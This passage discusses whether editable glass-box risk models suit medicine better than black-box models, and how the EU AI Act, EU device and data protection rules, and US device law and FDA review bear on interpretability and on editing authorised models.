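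The lack of outcome data weakens the case for editing, but it is not evidence that black-box models are safer. Supporters of testing want evidence from studies of real decisions, and by that standard hospitals do not yet have enough reason to trust an edited additive model either.

### What the law requires

Neither European nor American law requires a medical risk model to be a glass-box model. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI systems as high-risk if they are medical devices that an outside body must assess. Manufacturers must design these systems so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately, describe the systems' limits, and allow for human oversight. A manufacturer could try to meet these requirements by adding clear instructions and an explanation to a black-box model.

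The EU's separate medical device rules require clinical evidence. Cinà and colleagues note that these rules also regulate user training. They don't think explanation methods are mature enough for regulators to require a particular one, and suggest that developers should instead have to justify the method they choose.

Weld and Bansal cite European data protection law, which is sometimes said to give people a right to an explanation, as a reason to make AI intelligible. The law's rules on automated decisions mainly concern decisions made without meaningful human involvement, so they often don't cover a decision by a doctor who considers a risk score along with other evidence.

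In the United States, readability can affect whether a program counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions if the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations and doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. A small additive model could probably meet that condition more easily than a neural network, though software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption. Programs that count as devices can still be black boxes. The Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, most of them for medical images.

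Device regulations also limit who can edit a model. A manufacturer that redraws a risk curve in an authorised device may need a new review, because the change alters the predictions the regulator assessed. US law lets the manufacturer and the regulator agree on certain kinds of change in advance. Such an agreement could cover routine retraining more easily than the correction of a dangerous rule nobody has found yet.
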